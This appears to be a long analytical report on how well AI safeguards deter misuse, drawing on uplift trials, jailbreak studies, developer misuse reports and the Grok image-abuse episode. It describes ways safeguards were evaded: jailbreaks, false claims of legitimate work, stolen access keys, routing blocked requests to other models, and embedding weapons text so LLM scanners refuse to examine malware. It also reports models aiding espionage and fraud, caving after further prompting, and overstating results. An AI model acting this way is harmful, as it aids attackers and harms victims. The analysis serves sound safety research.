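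Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer several ways to make an attacker repeat the work of getting past its safeguards. It updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might afford. It suspends accounts that keep making suspicious requests, then bans them, and it verifies identities so that banned users can't sign up again. No real developer has shown that it does all this at that speed.

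### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some harmful project. Without AI, 1% of them succeed, and with an unprotected AI, 3% do. The AI raises the number of successes from 10 to 30 a year.

The developer then introduces a safeguard, and 80% of the attackers continue without the AI. Those 800 attempts produce 8 successes, and the remaining 200 produce 6. The total is 14, so the AI now adds 4 successes a year and the safeguard prevents 16.

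Next, somebody posts a universal jailbreak online. While it works, every attacker uses it, and the AI adds successes at the old rate of 20 a year. If the jailbreak stays open for *d* days, the number of successes the AI adds that year is

20 × d/365 + 4 × (365 − d)/365 = 4 + 16d/365

The answer is about 6.6 with *d* = 60 and about 4.2 with *d* = 5. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger safeguard.

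| Attackers who give up on the AI | Successes added, no shared jailbreak | Jailbreak open 5 days | Jailbreak open 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 6.0 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

A safeguard that deters 70% of attackers and takes five days to repair does slightly better than one that deters 80% and takes 60 days. A strong safeguard also loses more of its benefit when repair is slow. Over the year, an open jailbreak increases the added harm by 38% in the first row and by about 150% in the last.

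There is little reason to expect only one jailbreak a year, since government testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of tests on GPT-5.6. If six appeared one after another and each worked for 60 days, the middle safeguard would let through 19.8 added successes, almost the same number as with no safeguard. If each worked for five days, it would let through 5.3.

Account bans can still work while a jailbreak is open. Suppose the developer's monitoring catches half of the people using the AI for harm before the answers help them, and those people can't get back in. Every figure in the table then halves. The middle safeguard with a 60-day jailbreak would let through 3.3 added successes, fewer than the 4.2 with fast repair alone. Using both measures would reduce the figure to 2.1. Halving is probably optimistic, because a jailbreak that fools the classifiers may also help the account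 avoid detection, and some banned users will get another account.

The example also assumes that all attackers hear about the jailbreak on the first day and benefit from it immediately. That is roughly right for an attack that takes an afternoon. Someone with months of laboratory work ahead would get less out of five days of unrestricted answers, because they can't yet ask about problems they haven't run into.

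### How fast a repair has to be

Clymer and colleagues tested this with a simulation. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards at once. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected AI allows. Risk climbs quickly and then levels off at a higher rate than before the jailbreak.

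In their example, the yearly risk passes the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appears, because novices need months to finish a harmful project even with full help from the AI. The developer has promised to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month of foreseeing a problem, so it acts in time.

The three-month figure depends on example settings and is not an estimate for any real system. Clymer and colleagues chose the settings, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary. The simulation is useful for comparing how long a developer takes to notice and respond with how long an attacker takes to turn answers into harm. The developer also has to keep checking the safeguards after release. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, points out that people will find new ways around the safeguards and that more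 people will try.

A response that takes a month would be too slow for harms that take only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. They also think the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for anyone to assemble a representative set of requests. The method suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks on all three counts. It suits a universal policy least, because such a policy covers every route to every harm. A developer could estimate how much harm its safeguards prevent in each domain separately, but it could hardly produce a single estimate for all misuse.

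### How much uplift is there to prevent?

A safeguard can't prevent more harm than the AI would have added. The invented example assumes that AI triples the success rate, and researchers have some real evidence from biology to compare with that assumption.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in an actual laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with or without AI. Both groups could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could not use AI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the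 trial comes fairly close to measuring the unprotected AI in Clymer and colleagues' model.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. Nine successes are weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

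They pooled the results from all five tasks, using a method they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with no benefit, or even a small handicap, but it makes a tripling unlikely.

Other results also suggested a modest benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the stage. The models were less useful for the task of choosing the right pieces of DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

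In the pooled analysis, the estimated improvement across the three core tasks was 1.32 times. If AI raised the success rate in the worked example from 1% to 1.32%, it would add 3.2 successes a year instead of 20, and the same safeguard would prevent about 2.6 instead of 16. At the upper end of the estimate's interval, 2.35 times, the safeguard would prevent about 10.8. This is a crude use of the trial, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so its success rates are not the chance that a novice could make a weapon.

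### Why written tasks show more uplift

The measured effects are much larger in desk-based tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing study, AI multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

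Part of the gap between 4.7 and 1.42 arises because 4.7 compares odds, whereas Hong and colleagues compared chances. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When the chance of success rises, the odds rise by a larger factor, and the difference is greater when the starting chance is higher. If 20% of an internet-only group succeed, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a 54% chance, or 2.7 times the original. Starting from 50%, the same 4.7 would raise the chance to 82%, only 1.6 times the original.

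That is only part of the explanation. The laboratory trial's most favourable result for AI, in growing cells, is about 1.8 when converted to odds. The larger reason is probably that a protocol is a document, and language models are good at writing documents. A novice in a laboratory also has to carry out the steps, notice when the cells look unhealthy, and work out whether a mistake was the model's or their own. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had o3, but they may not have known what to ask it or been able to recognise a wrong answer.

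Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss on desk-based tasks, where the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Novices with AI still beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Experts expected AI to help more in the laboratory than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) before the results came out. They forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but less than 7% of each group did. This error is a reason for caution about Clymer and colleagues' model, because most of its inputs come from asking experts.

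The laboratory trial also tested models that are now old. When it began in June 2025, participants had o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of 39. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. There appears to be no public laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the upper limit of 2.62 may no longer hold. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing should routinely measure what people can do with a model beyond what conventional tools already allow. For now, developers have to extrapolate from models several generations old to estimate how much difference their safeguards make in the laboratory.

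### Are a jailbroken model's answers worse?

A safeguard might still help after it fails, if getting past it made the answers less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to measure this without having to judge whether a bomb recipe would work. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, where the right answers are known, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the results. They defined the loss, or "tax", as

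(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school mathematics problems right. Under the most damaging jailbreak it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of the answers correct. A jailbreak's success at getting an answer didn't predict the answer's quality. For most attacks, the losses were similarly high across the three sizes of Llama that Nikolić and colleagues compared.

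Newer models seem to lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of biology-related science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7% on average and about 2% under the strongest attack. Even jailbroken, it scored higher than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

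The two studies differ on whether greater capability helps. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one generation of Llama, all weaker than today's leading models. In the newer study, by Zhu and colleagues, most of the attacks came from experienced red teamers. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and counted the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Their study is the better guide to current models. It also suggests that the big losses Cunningham and colleagues saw on Claude Opus 4 won't last as models improve.

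All these figures come from questions with one right answer. Zhu and colleagues found bigger losses on questions that demand more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task that Opus 4.6 carried out on its own, a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Small losses could also add up. If a project had ten consecutive steps and each was 7.7% less likely to succeed, the chance of completing all ten would fall by more than half (0.923¹⁰ ≈ 0.45), unless the person noticed the errors, which novices in a laboratory are not good at doing, and tried again.

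Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers meaningfully less accurate when arguing that a model is safe. Clymer and colleagues already follow this advice by defining a universal jailbreak as one that gives the same answers as unrestricted access. Any loss of accuracy is better treated as extra protection, because it varies so much between attacks and attackers will prefer jailbreaks that preserve accuracy.

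### The numbers nobody has

The most important invented number in the worked example is the share of attackers who give up on the AI, which is set at 80%. If only 10% gave up, the safeguard would prevent 2 successful attacks a year instead of 16. Nobody has measured this share well among people who intend harm.

The closest evidence is a study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards. This is weak evidence that only about 10% of people would give up, because the participants were doing assigned work and some had experience testing language models. The questions came from biology tests, and developers may have meant their models to answer many of them. Only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. The result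 suggests that ordinary safeguards in 2025 rarely stopped a motivated amateur with several models to choose from, but it is little help in predicting how a frightened or impatient person would respond to a strong biology classifier and the prospect of a ban.

The number of attempts and the damage per success are just as uncertain. Doubling either one doubles the harm in every cell of the table, so a developer can choose between a stronger classifier and a faster repair team without knowing them. It does need them to decide whether its safeguards prevent enough harm to justify the legitimate work they block. A developer could measure repair speed by counting the days between a jailbreak's first use and its repair, but it would have to discover the first use.

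A developer can't tell from its own logs how many people give up. The logs can show that a blocked user never came back, but not whether that person abandoned the project, carried on with a search engine or went to another model. The worked example assumes that everyone who leaves then has a 1% chance of success. If they found another AI that gave them a 2% chance, the safeguard would prevent 8 successes a year instead of 16, and the developer's logs would look the same.

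## What do records of real misuse show?

A developer's logs stop when a blocked user leaves, but the records on that user's own computer may continue. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of prompts on the machine where they run. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, analyses logs from offenders' machines running tools including these two, Google's Gemini, and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The offenders had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

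### Logs from offenders' machines

The offenders used AI to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns on a larger scale and look for software flaws. Biasini concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection" with any of the models. In these logs and in developers' own reports, people usually got past refusals by falsely claiming to be doing legitimate work.

In two of the cases, a model did refuse. One operator gave up on a restricted model and switched to an unrestricted version, which completed the task. Another ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails, and the model objected only after the operator had working tools. Biasini counts both as failures of the guardrails. In the first case, though, the restricted model gave no help, which is all a refusal can achieve. The victim was no better off, because the operator had a substitute.

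Prior skill largely determined what offenders achieved. Novices could assemble malicious programs that worked, but the programs had few functions and the novices could barely improve them. Advanced users got sophisticated results from the same kinds of tools. Axios describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to turn public information about a serious software flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. Cisco believes the hacker is a novice or intermediate programmer. The system scanned 9,180 computers and collected credentials and source code from 54 of them, only about 0.6%, but the hacker might not have broken into any without AI.

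Many of the people in the logs were hunting for bug bounties, and when a model helps with a genuine one, its guardrails haven't failed. Even in hindsight, it isn't always clear whether the work was legitimate. In a separate case that Anthropic investigated, an attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bounties from two of the companies he was extorting. Biasini is sympathetic to the developers, and says in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that it is hard to see how a model can support legitimate security researchers and keep criminals from doing the same type of work.

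### What Anthropic saw from its side

Developers can see the same behaviour across all users of their own model, but not on other models. The best-known case is GTG-1002, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

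Anthropic detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It does not give a start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the campaign ran before it was detected. The report describes more trouble from Claude's errors than from its refusals. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

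Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and, for some of them, reports unusually openly what Claude refused.

| Case | What Claude refused | What Claude helped with | Detection and duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | No refusals listed | Attack tools and a search engine for stolen personal data | Ran for a month on stolen access keys |
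| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | No refusals listed | Scanning, break-ins and data theft | One stolen key in use for about three weeks |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Daily radio scripts, social media posts and staff contracts | Tip from outside investigators; duration not given |
| Chinese security services watching dissidents | A report on suppressing unrest, at first | The same kind of report after further prompting, with ten people to target | Neither given |
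| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Many of the surveillance tools | Neither given |

Claude mostly refused requests that stated the harm openly, but it often helped with the software and paperwork for the same projects, which looked ordinary. In the most extreme case, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for a network of fake dating apps, posing as real people. It stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse.

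The proposed remedy, judging the whole account, has a more mixed record. It caught GTG-1002, whose individual requests looked legitimate, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Slow detection is a general problem. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban after three weeks comes too late for the first victims and mainly protects later ones.

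Bans also depend on knowing who is using an account. The hacktivist's scanner found access keys that legitimate Anthropic customers had exposed by accident, and his traffic was mixed in with theirs. He got into the systems of at least 14 of his 42 targets. In another case, the operator of a banned platform was back within days. Bans also don't disable what a user has already built. One subscriber used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Closing his account interrupted further development but didn't shut down the system, which runs locally on other models.

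### Does skill matter?

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, the 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts. Of the users, 560 sought help with malware, but only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Refusals might explain part of that difference, or most offenders might want help with preparation. The study counts techniques rather than refusals, so it can't settle the question.

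Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Biasini's finding that skill largely determined success, because Biasini looked at the quality of what people built. Guru and colleagues measured how worrying a case was, and they warn that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice who gets a lot of help from the model scores highly for the model's contribution, even if the resulting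 malware is poor.

The cases in Anthropic's later report show convincingly that one skilled person can now do the work of a team. They don't support the report's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The attackers were often lone operators or small groups, but few were beginners. The hacktivist built his own scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented flaw. Two members of a Chinese group were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

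### Reports from OpenAI and Google

The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are of a different kind, mainly romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. OpenAI finds that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described this trend. One of its examples is an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A refusal by one developer affects only one stage of such an operation, and the developer may not see the rest.

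Google can see somewhat more, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) explains that Google's September report combined Mandiant's investigations with misuse of Gemini and activity in criminal forums. One campaign using several AI agents could compromise thousands of credentials in six hours. According to Ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew article on the same findings, Google blocked the accounts and projects involved in the hostile activity it identified. But a Chinese espionage group had installed open models on its victims' cloud systems, where no developer could monitor them.

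Ynet also describes a criminal group that put text about weapons of mass destruction into its malicious code so that security scanners based on language models would refuse to examine the file. A blanket refusal in a defensive tool can therefore protect the attacker, and counts of false refusals among human users would not include this harm.

Google's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers both Gemini and other companies' tools. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at a much larger scale. Google's report, like Anthropic's, also describes a trade in stolen access to AI models. That trade is modest evidence that hosted models remain valuable to criminals despite their safeguards. If refusals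 made these models useless for crime, stolen access would presumably sell mainly to people who wanted cheap AI for other purposes.

### The people missing from the records

All of these sources over-represent people who kept trying. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for malicious code and receive a refusal. Of these, 900 give up after two requests each. The other 100 send 200 requests each, and 90 of them get what they want. Suppose also that every request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving a trace that an investigator later finds. The expected numbers of people on record are

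gave up: 900 × (1 − 0.999²) ≈ 1.8

kept trying: 100 × (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 18.1

About 16 of these 20 people succeeded, so the investigator would see a success rate of 82%, although only 9% of the original group got the code. If nobody had given up, and everyone had succeeded as often as the persistent users did, the recorded rate would be 90%. With 20 cases, the investigator would find it very hard to distinguish a safeguard that stops nine people in ten from one that stops one in ten. There would be far more cases if nobody gave up, but that helps only if someone knows how many people tried.

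These numbers are invented, but real records have the same bias, and the way cases are selected makes it stronger. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify their techniques, which must have excluded most people who asked once and left. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

The records are also biased in the opposite direction because they leave out careful offenders, who may get past refusals more easily than the people they include. Cisco's logs came from people who made security mistakes, and a developer's reports contain only people the developer caught. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because one concerns how many people stop and the other concerns how well those who continue do.

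Publishers also have commercial interests. Cisco sells security products, and Axios reports that Biasini advises companies to build their own guardrails rather than trust those of the models. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the company's November findings and also promotes its Gemini-based defence product. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report, according to the broadcaster WDBO, and a company in that position benefits from looking vigilant.

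Anthropic's admissions of failure are more persuasive than its reported successes, because it had good reason not to report weak guardrails. It says that Claude refused one request for a surveillance report but gave in after further prompting, and that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Cisco also reports weak guardrails, though it would be expected to.

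### What would measure deterrence

To measure deterrence, a developer would have to start with everyone it refused and follow what each person did next. Two quantities matter most. Let *s* be the share of refused users who try again and *g* the chance that a new attempt gets the help they wanted. If both stay the same after every refusal, the chance that a refused user eventually gets help is

P = sg / (1 − s(1 − g))

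Suppose *g* is 0.8, so that most new attempts succeed. If 90% of users try again after each refusal, about 88% of those initially refused eventually get help. If only 20% try again, about 17% do. Cisco's logs suggest that *g* is high for the people in them, but they contain almost no information about *s*, the share who try again. People who cite the logs as proof that refusals don't work are assuming that *s* is close to 1.

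A developer could estimate both from its own records. Reviewers would first need to separate offenders from the many legitimate users who run into false refusals, which they could do for a sample of accounts. The developer could then compare requests that scored just above a safety classifier's blocking threshold with those just below it. These requests should be very similar, so any difference in what the users did afterwards would mostly be due to the block. Publishing the results by subject would let outsiders compare the general refusals with the biology and cyber classifiers.

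The developer would still not know where the people who left had gone. Logs from offenders' machines can sometimes show this, since one computer may hold records from several AI tools, which is how Cisco saw an operator change models. Developers could also share information about banned users, as Anthropic and its partners already do in serious cases. A study that combined these sources would start with all refused users and follow at least some of them to their next tool.

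### How far the claim holds for cybercrime

There is good evidence that refusals barely slow people who are already committing cybercrime and keep trying after a refusal. In the published cases, these people got most of what they wanted with little apparent difficulty. Laboratory tests support the same conclusion, since experts needed only minutes to get around refusals in areas other than biology. However, none of the published records measures how many hours refusals took from criminals. Nor do the records show that refusals deter hardly anyone, because casual users who gave up would leave almost no trace.

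The evidence also mainly concerns general safeguards. In its September report, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found none on Fable or Mythos, which have much stronger cyber restrictions. These domain-specific safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was available for only part of the period, few people have access to Mythos, and criminals had no need to struggle with a restricted model while the others worked. Anthropic might also have missed some cases. The result is encouraging for domain-specific safeguards, but it is weak evidence that they would hold if every model had them.

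### Why the record says little about biology

Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists, most of them linked to state institutions. The company does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, but it is concerned because their research is dual-use. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a refusal would stop a lone novice who wanted to make a weapon.

The records contain some evidence about the classifiers. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application had come through an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had found that his customers disliked these blocks, and he built a system to send blocked requests to a competitor's model. In another case, a researcher spent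 weeks planning avian influenza experiments, but could use only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judges that the help these models gave was mostly clerical. In both cases the domain safeguard changed what people did, whereas most of the cyber cases don't show that general refusals had this effect.

The classifier left the other three cases largely unblocked. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the classifier allowed it because the work aimed to weaken the virus. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly without interruption, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to police new research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't separate benefit from harm at this level.

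The number of cases is also uninformative. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In cybercrime, investigators can check a developer's report against stolen data and compromised computers. But a biological weapons project might produce nothing visible for years, so there could be no known attacks because the safeguards worked, because nobody tried, or because somebody is still working on a weapon.

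## What would be lost without broad safeguards?

The case for universal policies starts with people who ask once and give up, who leave almost no trace in the records of misuse. If most potential offenders are not determined, even a weak obstacle should stop many of them. Defenders of broad safeguards add that a list of dangerous domains omits everyday harms such as fraud, harassment and sexual images of real people, and any harm nobody foresaw. They also point out that many harmful projects involve several domains, and that training a model to be harmful in one narrow area can make it more harmful in others.

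### What Grok did when nothing stood in the way

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. Users can mention the account under someone else's post and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok publishes the result as a reply. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or pose them sexually. They did not need a jailbreak. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes the requests as simple. It also reports that 95% of the Grok mentions it collected were replies to other people's posts.

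In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

Many of these images were harmless, and estimates of the sexual share depend on what each group counted. The *Times* used two AI models to check 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse and which Musk has sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images, counted men and children as well as women, and treated underwear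 and swimwear as sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the Center's count at 12,995 images, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million.

Neither figure is a count of victims. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center did not take users' prompts into account, so its total includes both altered photographs and pictures of invented people. The Center extrapolated its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes by the software that sorted the images could widen it.

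X first limited image generation on the network to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), while the separate Grok app stayed free. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January X announced a block on editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", which also applied to subscribers.

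*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an analysis for AI Forensics, found that 53% of sampled images from Grok's public account between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. But Grok still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits on request, and its app and website still produced sexual content in private. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the curbs and found that it still made sexualised pictures of people, even when warned that the subjects did not consent.

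### How much of the fall did the restrictions cause?

This before-and-after comparison is rough because no group of users kept the old version of Grok. In the same two weeks, French, British and Californian authorities opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Users may have become more nervous, or they may have lost interest, since a craze that took off with one celebrity's post could have ended without any restriction.

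The announced block on revealing clothing also can't explain the whole drop, because AI Forensics took its second sample on 13–14 January, before or just as X announced it. The payment limit would reduce the number of images, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce the share that are sexual. X may have tightened the model before saying so, which is roughly what AI Forensics suspects, or people may have changed what they asked for.

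The payment limit is still a useful example of a small obstacle. Verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues say that the number of images fell significantly but don't say by how much. Some people who lost access presumably moved to the free app, where none of these researchers counted images. Even there, the victim was better off in one respect, because the app doesn't automatically publish the picture under her own post.

 

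The surge itself is stronger evidence. Tools for making sexual fakes had existed for years. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work than an altered photo. But a great many people who had presumably never used such a forum were willing to type one sentence under a stranger's picture. Although the same help was already available elsewhere, as critics of refusals point out, making it easier to get still added an enormous amount of abuse.

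### Stopping most people can leave most of the harm

A small obstacle can deter nearly all users and still prevent only a minority of the harm. Suppose 950 casual users would each make two abusive images and 50 committed users would each make 100. A refusal that stops all the casual users and none of the committed ones deters 95% of users but prevents only 1,900 of 6,900 images, or 28%.

The published estimates for Grok count images rather than users, so they don't show whether a small group made most of the requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) concludes that this material survives new rules and disruptions to the sites that carry it, as would be expected if committed users account for much of it. But even two images made by a casual user may be enough to harm the victim, and she benefits from a refusal even if the total number of images doesn't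 fall.

### Warnings on a pornography site

Researchers outside AI have studied a similar obstacle with more data. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to UK users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. The warning stated that the material is illegal and directed users to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, the site added reThink, a simple chatbot with scripted replies. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results up to August 2023 for the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that ran the chatbot.

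The share of searches that triggered the warning fell over the whole period. More detailed records from one year covered about 2.18 million browsing sessions with at least one warning. Almost 82% of these sessions had only one warning, and about 0.15% continued after seven.

The data don't show that the warning stopped four people in five, because Scanlan and colleagues had no figures from before the warning and couldn't tell how many people would have searched only once anyway. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and some people who saw the warning weren't looking for anything illegal. The records also count sessions rather than people, so someone who came back five times in a private browser window and searched once each time would look like five people who had each stopped.

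Pornhub's decision to switch the chatbot off for most of July 2023 allows a better comparison.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Reworded warning, chatbot off | 0.088% |

If the chatbot accounts for the whole difference between the last two rows, it prevented roughly one in twelve of the searches that the warning alone would not have prevented. This effect is modest and uncertain. Much else could have changed over a year, and when the chatbot returned in August 2023, the rate was not statistically different from the rate in the original warning-only period. Scanlan and colleagues caution that the samples from that summer were small.

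Very few people took up the offer of help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and about 68 identified calls or chats. If the chatbot reduced searches, it probably worked mainly by interrupting people. Fear may have helped, since some callers panicked that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. An AI assistant's ordinary refusal carries no such threat, so it may deter fewer people than the warning did.

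Some users may have looked elsewhere, and the study could not track them. In 37% of the warned sessions, the first action was a search that triggered the warning, and those users typically stayed on the site and watched legal videos. This hints that warned users did not leave immediately, though they could still have gone to another site later.

Together, the study and the Grok surge make it plausible that small obstacles reduce casual misuse, but they give no reason to assume that such obstacles stop most of it. The persistent criminals in developers' records clearly weren't deterred.

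### Harms outside the listed domains

Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier is designed to ignore ransomware and phishing. A developer that relied only on such filters would have no safeguard against blackmail letters or harassment campaigns. These are common harms, and OpenAI's misuse reports contain far more romance scams than weapons projects. A general policy at least covers them, although Claude's work for the fake dating apps shows that such a policy can still fail to prevent a lot of misuse.

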